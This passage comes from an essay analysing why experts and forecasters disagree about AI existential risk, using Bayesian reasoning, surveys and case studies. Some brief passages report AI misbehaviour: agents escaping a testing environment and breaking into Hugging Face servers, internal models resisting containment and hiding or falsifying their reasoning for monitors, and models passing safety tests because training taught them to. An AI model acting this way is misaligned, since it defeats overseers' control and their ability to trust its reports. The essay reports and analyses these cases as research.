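Much of the narrowing comes from considering a wider range of outcomes. The groups' final median odds of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of about 210. For the wider range of outcomes by the same date, they differed by a factor of about 6.5, and extending the deadline to 3023 reduces this to about 1.6.

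But the groups were worried about different outcomes. When the institute asked about each outcome separately, the concerned group's medians for 2100 included a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction and a 3% chance that it would do so by accident. The sceptics' medians were 0.02% and 0.01%. Most of the sceptics' probability was on very low well-being, which they thought more likely than the concerned group did. They gave 4% to people using AI to make life miserable and 2.5% to AI doing so without human intent, compared with 2% and 1% in the concerned group. People can therefore agree on the total chance of a terrible outcome and still disagree about how likely extinction is.

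Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

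In follow-up interviews and written comments, sceptics explained why this might take centuries longer. Some important tasks may still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots may lag behind software, and people may decide not to use powerful AI widely, or may find it too expensive. The sceptics' median probability that AI of this kind would be developed but not widely used by 2100 was about 20%, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

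The two groups therefore disagree about 2100 partly because they disagree about when AI will become dangerous. The sceptics are thus less complacent than their 0.12% forecast suggests, and one of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". But the longer forecasts are not necessarily reliable, because most research on forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within two years, and many participants stressed that they had little confidence in their predictions about the distant future.

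### An evening at Harvard

A public event in March 2026 shifted its audience's views more in about an hour than the collaboration had shifted its sceptics' views in eight weeks. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who wrote the book with Yudkowsky, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

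About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but these figures are midpoints of the answer ranges, which makes the change look larger than it was. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer.

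People who already knew the subject moved least.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The 20% of experts who lowered their estimates of the risk were only two people, so the study is weak evidence that such discussions make experts less worried.

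Under Bayes' rule, someone who has already taken an argument into account shouldn't update again on hearing it repeated. This may partly explain why the concerned participants in 2023 moved so little in response to arguments. This explanation is less convincing for the sceptics, who read and heard a good deal that was new to many of them.

The Harvard study is weaker evidence about whether opponents converge, because its audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and heard mainly from one side. Some people may also have felt pressure to give higher answers after listening to Soares, though the survey was anonymous. Before the event, familiarity with the subject did not predict people's estimates. Afterwards, those who had known less about it tended to give higher estimates, so the discussion had created a difference between newcomers and experts.

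## Do the two sides regard each other as honest and competent?

After eight weeks, the participants in the 2023 collaboration could repeat each other's arguments, but they could do so without trusting each other. The case for convergence requires each side to think the other honest, competent and about as well informed as itself, and to know that the other side thinks the same of it. If a concerned researcher suspects that a sceptical colleague says only what an employer wants to hear, the colleague's 1% estimate gives the researcher little evidence about AI risk.

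Honesty and competence can fail separately. A sincere person can misjudge a risk, and a good judge of risk can keep quiet about it.

### What doubt does to a warning

Suppose a colleague warns of danger 90% of the time when it is real and 10% of the time when it is not. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of 9. Now suppose there is a chance *m* that the colleague would give the warning 90% of the time either way, perhaps from self-interest or habit. If the danger is real, a warning is still 90% likely. If it is not, the chance of a warning is a mixture of 10% and 90%, so the likelihood ratio becomes

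0.9 / (0.1 × (1 − *m*) + 0.9 × *m*)

A listener who starts with a 10% credence in the danger should respond like this.

| *m* before the warning | Likelihood ratio | Credence in the danger afterwards | *m* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 25% | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 17% | 0.83 |

The last column shows a side effect. This listener thinks the danger unlikely, and so expects a truth-tracking colleague to warn only 18% of the time. A colleague who warns whether or not the danger is real does so 90% of the time. The warning is therefore evidence that the colleague is not tracking the truth, as well as evidence of danger. A second listener who starts with the same *m* of 0.25 but a 90% credence in the danger would end with an *m* of only 0.27. Two people who start with the same opinion of a speaker can therefore hear the same warning and end with very different opinions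 of the speaker, without any ill will.

*Aumann’s Agreement Revisited*, a LessWrong post, has a more extreme example. A and B each privately consult an oracle about a coin toss, and each oracle is right 99% of the time. A's oracle says heads and B's says tails. If A trusted B completely, the two reports would cancel out and A's credence in tails would rise to 50%. But A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is irrational on this subject and would say tails regardless. When B says tails, A's credence in tails rises only from 1% to 4.6%, while A's credence that B is irrational rises from 20% to about 93%. B reasons the same way about A.

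This result depends on A being certain that A is rational. If A thought there was a 20% chance that A was the irrational one, who would say heads whatever happened, the situation would be symmetrical and A would be back at 50%.

The post also borrows an example from E. T. Jaynes's textbook on probability, in which a Mr N announces on television that a common drug is unsafe. Two viewers, who both use Bayes' rule correctly, start out 90% confident that the drug is safe. One thinks Mr N would be only 1% likely to say this if the drug were safe, and that viewer's confidence falls to 8%. The other thinks he would be 99% likely to say it even if the drug were safe, and stays at 90%.

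A reader of the post objected that mistrust "only pushes the paradox back one step", because people's estimates of each other's trustworthiness ought to converge too. This is right for ideal reasoners with a common prior, since a colleague's reliability is one more fact for them to agree on. Real people who try to reach that agreement have to discuss each other's trustworthiness instead of AI.

### Accusations of dishonesty

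A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. It compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand, and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, replied in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He objected that such dismissiveness would be surprising in an ordinary scientific dispute, given the standing of scientists like Stuart Russell who had raised the concern. He pointed out that people with interests at stake may also have a reason to disparage whoever raises a warning. He advised filtering out attacks on motives unless they bear on the credibility of what the person says.

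In the calculation above, a motive matters only if it raises *m*. A firm can profit from a true warning, so showing that it profits is not enough to show that *m* is higher. The editorial's argument is also weaker against university researchers than against company executives.

Critics of the concerned side don't agree on whether the warnings are good for business. In October 2026 LeCun said that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, harm the AI industry when they say AI could kill everyone. He called it "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. If he is right, profit is a poor explanation of the warnings, unless they attract investors while frightening everyone else, which is possible. Investors still bought shares in Anthropic's stock market offering, although Kennedy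 (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, observed afterwards that Amodei had warned them.

LeCun questioned some people's honesty, saying that many who work in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He explained that he meant effective altruists.

The concerned side has made a similar accusation. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, said in July 2025 that many people in big companies were "downplaying the risk publicly". Kumar (2025), in *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'*, reports that Hinton thought many of the companies' leaders were well aware of the dangers. Hinton made an exception for Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who he said understood the risks and wanted to do something about them.

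Hinton's accusation may fit some executives, but it is a weak explanation of LeCun's view. LeCun dismissed the risk of extinction while he worked for Meta and still does after leaving, though he has since founded his own AI company.

### Accusations of bad judgement

Accusations of bad judgement have been blunter. LeCun called Amodei "deluded" and later "crazy", and said that "paranoia" leads effective altruists in AI companies to make poor decisions. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another prominent sceptic, dismissed talk of human extinction by 2030 as an absurd fantasy.

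In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a few decades. Huang said this figure was "not grounded on science" (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*) and called predictions of doom hurtful (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*). Hinton answered that he was only pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

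Neither reply deals with the other's point. A bad record on other predictions would be a reason to trust Hinton less, but nothing that has happened so far could refute a 10% to 20% chance of extinction over several decades. The bus example shows why a 10% risk would be unacceptable, but it gives Huang no reason to believe the risk is 10%.

LeCun's criticism included one claim that people can check. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun blamed the "leaky" design of the test environment and said many AI companies do not understand cybersecurity. A concerned researcher could accept all this and become more worried, because the same companies are building more powerful systems.

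Price's complaint about sceptics also concerns judgement. He called *Nature*'s dismissiveness "little short of reckless". His principle, "big bang, low bar", is that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. He thinks anyone who sets aside the risk of extinction has to be extremely sure of being right, and he asks whether the dismissive experts have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong.

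This is a good argument about what to do, but it doesn't show that the sceptics' credences are too low. Price suggests one serious accident in ten million flights as a crude limit on the acceptable risk from AI. The median sceptic's 0.12% in the 2023 collaboration is 12,000 times higher than that. This sceptic could therefore accept Price's principle without raising their estimate toward the concerned group's 20%.

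### Respect across the divide

Not everyone treats the other side with contempt. Price wrote that there were "major figures on both sides". Marcus defended Jacob Coxon, a man he disagreed with. After working at OpenAI and Anthropic, Coxon said publicly that staff there sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by 2030. Marcus wrote that people were lying about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence. He accepted Coxon's account of what people at the two companies think, but considered some of Coxon's other claims speculative or outside his expertise. This is a sensible way to use testimony, because Marcus could raise his estimate of how worried the staff are without raising his estimate of the danger nearly as much.

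But these are cases of one person respecting another, and the theorem-based argument requires both people to know that the respect is mutual. Public examples of that are rare, partly because journalists are more likely to report insults than courtesy. Hanson and Yudkowsky came fairly close, since each thought the other worth years of argument, but they still disagreed about foom. A lack of respect therefore cannot be the whole explanation of the split.

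### Who counts as an expert?

People who agree that everyone is honest may still disagree about who is competent to judge AI risk. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, safety researchers have studied how attempts to control them fail, and forecasters have a record of turning mixed evidence into accurate probabilities. Estimating the risk by 2100 requires all of these skills, and none of the groups has a record of predicting anything like an AI catastrophe.

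Price recommends listening to experts, "insofar as you can tell who they are". He compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather damaged the seals in its booster rockets. The engineers who had argued against the launch worked for the company that made the boosters, so it was clear who the experts were. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per launch, but the NASA engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. People within one organisation can therefore disagree a thousandfold about the risk of a machine that has already flown.

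Price admits that the comparison is imperfect, since nobody has yet built the kind of AI that worries people most. Researchers who train today's models know future models only indirectly, whereas an engineer who designed a seal has direct knowledge of it.

Cowen and Hanson advised John and Mary to pool their evidence about whose eyesight was better. Similar evidence about AI experts doesn't settle much. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio won the same prize for the same line of work, but Hinton and Bengio are deeply worried and LeCun is not. That is a two-to-one majority for concern, but three people are a tiny sample.

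Time spent on the subject is just as hard to interpret. In the 2022 tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. A concerned researcher can take this as a sign of knowledge, and some sceptics may be unfamiliar with the ideas that safety researchers use. A sceptic can reply that people rarely spend 200 hours on a danger unless they already believe in it. Both interpretations are reasonable, so each side can honestly choose the definition of "expert" that favours its own people.

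### Can insiders say what they think?

The argument for convergence treats what people say as evidence of what they believe, so it matters whether employees of AI companies can speak freely. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

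OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

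The three researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that she had been using this access for recruiting, with permission, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been discussing with other companies how to keep AI systems' reasoning readable to humans, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety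 ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three also denied leaking information to the press about a new model that might be harder to monitor.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. Staff may have broken a rule about sensitive information while the rules for working with outside investigators were still "being developed in real time", according to the letter.

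The value of insiders' testimony depends less on OpenAI's reasons than on what the remaining employees think those reasons were. Korbak et al. wrote that their former colleagues, for whom they expressed "the utmost respect", had become afraid to speak. Later that month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect the company's whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar complaint in 2024, describing a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of advanced AI (Fortune, 2024).

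Fear of speaking can make silence much less reassuring, but unlike a habit of raising false alarms, it need not weaken the warnings that get out. Suppose a company suppresses half of all its employees' warnings, whether or not they are justified. The remaining warnings keep their likelihood ratio of 9, because suppression has made true and false ones rarer by the same factor. If the truth-tracking colleague is free to speak and says nothing, the listener's credence should fall from 10% to about 1%. If the company suppresses half of the warnings, silence should lower it only to about 6%.

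So an outsider who thinks that AI companies discourage dissent should be little reassured by quiet employees, but should not assume that all of them are secretly worried either. Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so many staff were willing to take a public position under their own names. People who resign may speak more freely than those who stay, but they are not a representative sample, because contented employees have no occasion to write a farewell letter. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) describes at least four senior people leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week that February, some with public warnings.

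### Is distrust a fair way out?

Distrust can be a good reason not to converge. A listener with an *m* of 0.5 should move from 10% to 17%, and a bystander who expected the listener to reach 50% would be wrong to call the listener stubborn.

Anyone can find a reason for distrust after hearing an unwelcome opinion, and the opinion itself will seem to be one. In the table, the listener with an *m* of 0.25 ends up 63% sure that the colleague would have warned regardless. The listener's credence of 25% already accounts for this increased suspicion. Reassessing the warning with less trust in the colleague would count the same doubt twice, giving a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and a credence of 14%.

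Distrusting many people is also much harder than distrusting one. Suppose ten colleagues give the warning, and the listener has an *m* of 0.5 for each of them separately. Each warning multiplies the odds by 1.8, so all ten should raise the listener's credence from 10% to more than 97%. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that all ten track the truth and a 50% chance that all ten would warn regardless. Then the ten warnings should raise the listener's credence only to 18%, barely more than a single warning would.

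This may be why the accusations so often target groups. LeCun blames a movement and Hinton blames big companies. If either influence shaped many people's opinions, those opinions together would be little more evidence than one. Both accusations have some basis, but neither applies to everyone on the other side. More than half of the experts in the 2022 tournament had never been to an effective altruism meetup, and most of the sceptical superforecasters were not executives with a stake in an AI company.

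Distrust is a justified reason not to converge if it rests on something other than the disputed opinion, such as a record of failed forecasts or a rule against speaking, and if the person would count the same thing against an ally. LeCun's point about cybersecurity meets the first condition, but his claim that Amodei is deluded meets it only if he has evidence besides Amodei's views on AI. *Nature*'s point about investment also meets the first condition, but the second would require equal suspicion of companies that profit from playing the risk down. Whether either side is actually biased is a separate question, and most of these accusations come with too little evidence to answer it.

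Even justified distrust of a person only reduces the weight of that person's opinion and doesn't make their arguments unsound. If LeCun is right that the Hugging Face agents escaped because of bad engineering, his argument holds whatever his motives are, and so does any sound argument from Amodei.

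## Do the experts hold evidence and models they cannot easily share?

Two honest, competent people with a common prior can still disagree if they know different things. A and B disagreed at first in the nine-state example, but agreed after four announcements because each could work out exactly what the other's number implied. Nobody can do that with an AI expert's estimate, which may rest on twenty years of building software or on the behaviour of a model the public has never seen.

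If such differences explain the split over AI catastrophe, experts should move closer together as they come to know the same things.

### What AI researchers know about AI safety

Perhaps sceptical researchers have never come across the arguments for concern. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to look into this. Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students and some safety researchers from a fellowship that Field also held. About 10% replied. Two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% on AI safety.

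Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, most of them based on common objections to worrying about AI. Their answers tended to form two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" thought that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to seek self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters overlapped. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

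Field also asked how well participants knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the argument about resources and off switches that swayed one sceptic in the 2023 collaboration. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" the term, but that share must be at least 37%.)

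Participants who knew less about AI safety tended to worry less. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the links were often weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

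Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it than people who think the worry is silly. Safety researchers learn the vocabulary at work, and many presumably chose the work because they were worried. The survey's low response rate makes it harder to tell which explanation is right. Sceptics who had read the safety literature and dismissed it might well have ignored the survey, in which case the sceptics who responded would be less informed than sceptics in general.

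The survey included a small experiment that tested whether learning about AI risk makes people more concerned. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages, such as an explanation of the danger by the computer scientist Stuart Russell or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction, then asked for their opinions again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This was a weak test, since the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached that part of the survey. The 2023 collaboration was a stronger test because its sceptics could explain instrumental convergence by the end, yet their risk estimates had hardly risen. Unfamiliarity may explain why some researchers are unconcerned, but it can't explain why the best-informed sceptics are.

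Researchers concerned about AI risk have gaps in their knowledge too. The safety researchers in Field's sample, of whom there were only about ten, knew less than the others about some technical parts of machine learning.

Instrumental convergence is easy to share with researchers who don't know the argument, since it takes one sentence to explain. 51% of participants expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, which suggests that many people reach something like it unaided.

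### Evidence inside AI companies

Companies keep other evidence secret. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff interviewed employees and saw data on how Anthropic trains its models, how much computing power it uses and how its unreleased models perform. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress was about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

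Private data can significantly change an estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that unreleased models defeat the argument that progress jumped once and otherwise kept to its old rate, though someone who looked only at public models could still make it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the process behind foom.) He adds that even METR's team had not expected such a large speed-up.

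A company's public statements may also leave out some of its doubts. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report estimating that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was only slightly under two, and Anthropic wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". An employee who read the private version and an outsider who read the public one could have come away with different impressions.

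After reading the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report, METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Faster research means that powerful AI will probably arrive sooner, which is alarming if you think it will be hard to control. LeCun could accept every number in METR's assessment and still expect engineers to keep control.

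Employees' accounts of unreleased models bear more directly on control. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. According to these sources, the models have been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may hold back even when doing so is costly.

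People who have seen the secret evidence still disagree, which suggests that it isn't the main cause of the split. Some of the insiders in Mills's account think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret it.

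Publishing everything would help, but it might not resolve much of the disagreement. Ajeya Cotra of METR wants companies to publish their evidence about risk so that others don't have to rely on private judgement. But Cotra also warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has a settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a safety test because it is safe, or because training taught it to pass such tests.

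Hanson and Yudkowsky were also disagreeing about foom in 2008, before any company had anything like today's models to hide. Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy, two of the most worried people in the debate, don't work for the companies that build these models.

Outsiders can learn something from secret evidence without seeing it. Mowshowitz argues that readers who were shocked by METR's findings should have changed their minds earlier. People inside the companies had been saying loudly that what they knew was alarming, so outsiders had good reason to expect alarming data. A and B learned from each other in the same way. How much an outsider should infer depends on how likely the insiders were to raise the alarm even without alarming evidence.

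### Different models of AI

Experts may also reason differently from facts they all know. A person's *model* of AI, as used here, is the set of beliefs about cause and effect that they use to work out what will probably happen.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find where such chains of reasoning diverge. They used episodes from April 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman podcast, which has featured long interviews with many prominent AI researchers and executives. Language models summarised what each guest had said about the effects of AI, broke the arguments down into premises and conclusions, and added any premises that an argument needed but the guest had left unstated. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work and produced the final version.

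The program found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. It compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, for a total of 9,182 pairs. It classified 7,526 pairs (82%) as inconsistent, meaning that one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. It then looked for the premises that clashed. A clash was derivative if settling another would make it disappear. The clashes that depended on no others were *root* disagreements.

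| Kind of claim | Average share of root disagreements | Average share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: what leads to what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast: what will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual: what is or was the case | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative: what is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

(The remaining 4% or so of root disagreements were about definitions.)

Guests on the two sides mentioned facts more than anything else, but they disagreed about facts only half as often as one would expect from how often they came up. About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes and forecasts, and few were about values.

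LeCun and Yampolskiy, interviewed in separate episodes, are the main example. LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually, so engineers can add safeguards as they go, much as they made jet engines safe over decades. He also argued that people can use good AI systems against any that go rogue. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that control would require enormously complex software to run without bugs for a century or more, even as it kept changing itself, and that a fatal mistake would leave no second chance.

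The program found seven clashes between these arguments and traced them to three underlying questions: whether AI will advance gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AI systems could make a disaster recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology applies to a disaster that nobody survives. It labelled the third question factual, but LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree on the entire history of technology and still disagree about whether AI fits the pattern. They may also disagree less than the program's output suggests. Yampolskiy's conclusion that nobody can *guarantee* permanent safety is compatible with LeCun's that the risks are manageable, and most people believe both about air travel.

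The numbers have other weaknesses. The 7,526 pairs reuse the same 193 conclusions, so they provide much less evidence than 7,526 separate disagreements would, and Koçak and colleagues widened their margins of error to allow for this. They also had two doctoral students check 200 of the extracted arguments, and both students accepted 196 without reservation. The students did not check how the language models later sorted the disagreements into types, and the figures in the table depend on that sorting. The interviews also span eight years, so a guest from 2018 may seem to disagree with a guest from 2026 mainly because AI had changed in between.

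Still, the main result fits the other evidence. The two sides in the 2023 collaboration also differed over forecasts and mechanisms. Koçak and colleagues saw the deepest division in the arguments on existential risk as between the view that people design AI and can therefore control it, and the view that AI's abilities emerge in ways its makers don't foresee. This is close to Field's division between AI as a tool and AI as an agent.

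The study shows where the experts' models differ, but not why. It covers only what people say, which may not be what convinced them. It also shows that a model is fairly easy to state, since LeCun's fits in a paragraph. The sense that one model is more plausible than another seems hard to pass on.

### When a model resists explanation

In 2021 Yudkowsky had a series of long discussions with Richard Ngo, a researcher then at OpenAI who also worked on AI risk. The two shared far more background than LeCun and Yampolskiy did, but Ngo still could not see why Yudkowsky was so confident.

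Ngo thought that Yudkowsky relied too heavily on a few powerful abstractions, such as recursive self-improvement and the idea of a mind that picks whichever actions will bring about what it wants. Ngo argued that such ideas become much messier in the real world, and that relying on them led Yudkowsky to expect sudden jumps and overlook a long middle period in which people could learn and prepare. As Ngo summarised it, Yudkowsky replied that most people have never worked with a truly deep generalisation, so they mistake one for empty talk.

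Ngo then asked what new predictions had come from expected utility theory, the theory behind these ideas. In it, an ideal agent weighs how much it wants each outcome by how probable the outcome is. Yudkowsky said that the theory's deep predictions are hard to notice because people had already made the same predictions on shallower grounds. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which in his view explains a great deal about human minds but yields few new predictions. Ngo objected that people easily overrate a theory that fits the known facts well, and that scientists protect themselves against this by demanding predictions in advance.

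When Ngo pressed him, Yudkowsky said he thought no AI could make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells without the world ending. Nobody is likely to run that test in time to settle the argument. He also expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. But Yudkowsky could reply that he was wrong about regulators, not about AI. A complicated model contains many assumptions, and a failed prediction doesn't show which to give up.

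By this stage the two were arguing about what counts as evidence for a theory. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no separate category for such disputes, though they do occur in the podcast. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom they compare with Yudkowsky, dismissed arguments about existential risk because they yield no testable predictions. People who disagree about what counts as evidence will keep reacting differently to the same facts, however many they share.

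Ngo and Yudkowsky also had a simpler misunderstanding, which discussing a rough probability helped to clear up. Yudkowsky had advised people to prepare for a "miracle", meaning an unforeseen development that would make the problem easier. Ngo thought the word implied a negligible probability, so he had not taken this as practical advice. He asked whether the chance of being saved by a miracle was more or less than 10%. Yudkowsky said less, partly because people were so badly prepared to take advantage of one.

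### What one number leaves out

A probability is a good summary of what someone thinks, but not of why they think it. Suppose two experts both start with a 10% credence in AI catastrophe and, after years of study, both reach 50%. Their odds have risen from 1/9 to 1, so each has seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. They now agree, and may think they have nothing left to discuss.

If their evidence is independent, their pooled odds should be 1/9 × 9 × 9 = 9, which is a credence of 90%. If they have read exactly the same papers, pooling adds nothing and they should stay at 50%. They may also have some evidence in common and some of their own. The shared evidence should then count once, and each expert's private evidence should be added to it:

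pooled odds = 1/9 × shared ratio × first private ratio × second private ratio

| Likelihood ratio of shared evidence | Likelihood ratio of each expert's private evidence | Pooled credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none shared) | 9 | 90% |
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 1 (none private) | 50% |
| 27 | 1/3 | 25% |

In the last row, both experts have read the same very alarming papers, and each has found a different reason to discount them. If they shared their reasons, both should become less worried than either is alone. Both experts say "50%" in all four rows, so a listener who hears only that cannot tell whether the right conclusion is 25% or 90%.

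Where experts learned an argument matters when people count how many accept it. In Koçak and colleagues' collection, twelve podcast guests relied on the same story, in which a superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for humans. If most of them learned it from the same few authors, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if all twelve had arrived at it independently.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public version of METR's assessment, without having seen the unredacted one, that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz then quoted both Cotra and METR. Someone who reads all three gets three opinions but only a little more evidence than METR alone provides. The staff who saw the private data have evidence that other readers lack, so their opinions deserve more weight.

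### Should an unshared model change an opponent's mind?

Unshared evidence and models can explain why experts start far apart and why discussion brings them together slowly. An engineer may need years to develop a sense of how complicated systems fail, and can't pass it on in a few video calls. Wei Dai made a similar point about how much two people would have to tell each other to reach agreement.

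They are a weaker explanation of why experts stay apart once they know each other's estimates. A person who can't explain a model can still report where it leads. Suppose a concerned expert and a sceptic share a prior of 10% and have independent evidence, which has taken the first to 50% and the second to 1%. The sceptic's odds have fallen from 1/9 to 1/99, so the sceptic's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1/11. The pooled odds are

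1/9 × 9 × 1/11 = 1/11

or a credence of about 8%. If the two know that they share this prior and trust each other, both should move to 8%, even if neither understands a word of the other's reasoning. In the 2023 collaboration, the participants knew a good deal about each other's reasoning and hardly moved.

An expert may say they have no need to change their view because they have already taken the other side's reasons into account. LeCun, for example, has certainly heard the argument that an existential disaster allows no second chance. If one expert really does know everything the other knows and more, only the other should change their view. But people on both sides say they have already considered the other's reasons. If each knew everything the other knew, they would have the same evidence, and with a common prior they would agree. So either at least one of them is mistaken about what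 the other knows, or something other than unshared evidence is causing their disagreement.

It also matters where a model came from. If an engineer trusts gradual improvement after watching it work on many systems, the model summarizes evidence, and an opponent should give it some weight even without seeing the details. But if LeCun thinks of jet engines and Yampolskiy of perpetual motion because those comparisons have always struck them as natural, neither comparison is evidence about AI. Ideal reasoners with a common prior wouldn't have this problem, since any difference between them must come from something one of them has observed. Real experts often can't tell which kind of model they have, and defending it for years is unlikely to help them find out.

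## Does scarce evidence leave the estimates to rest on priors?

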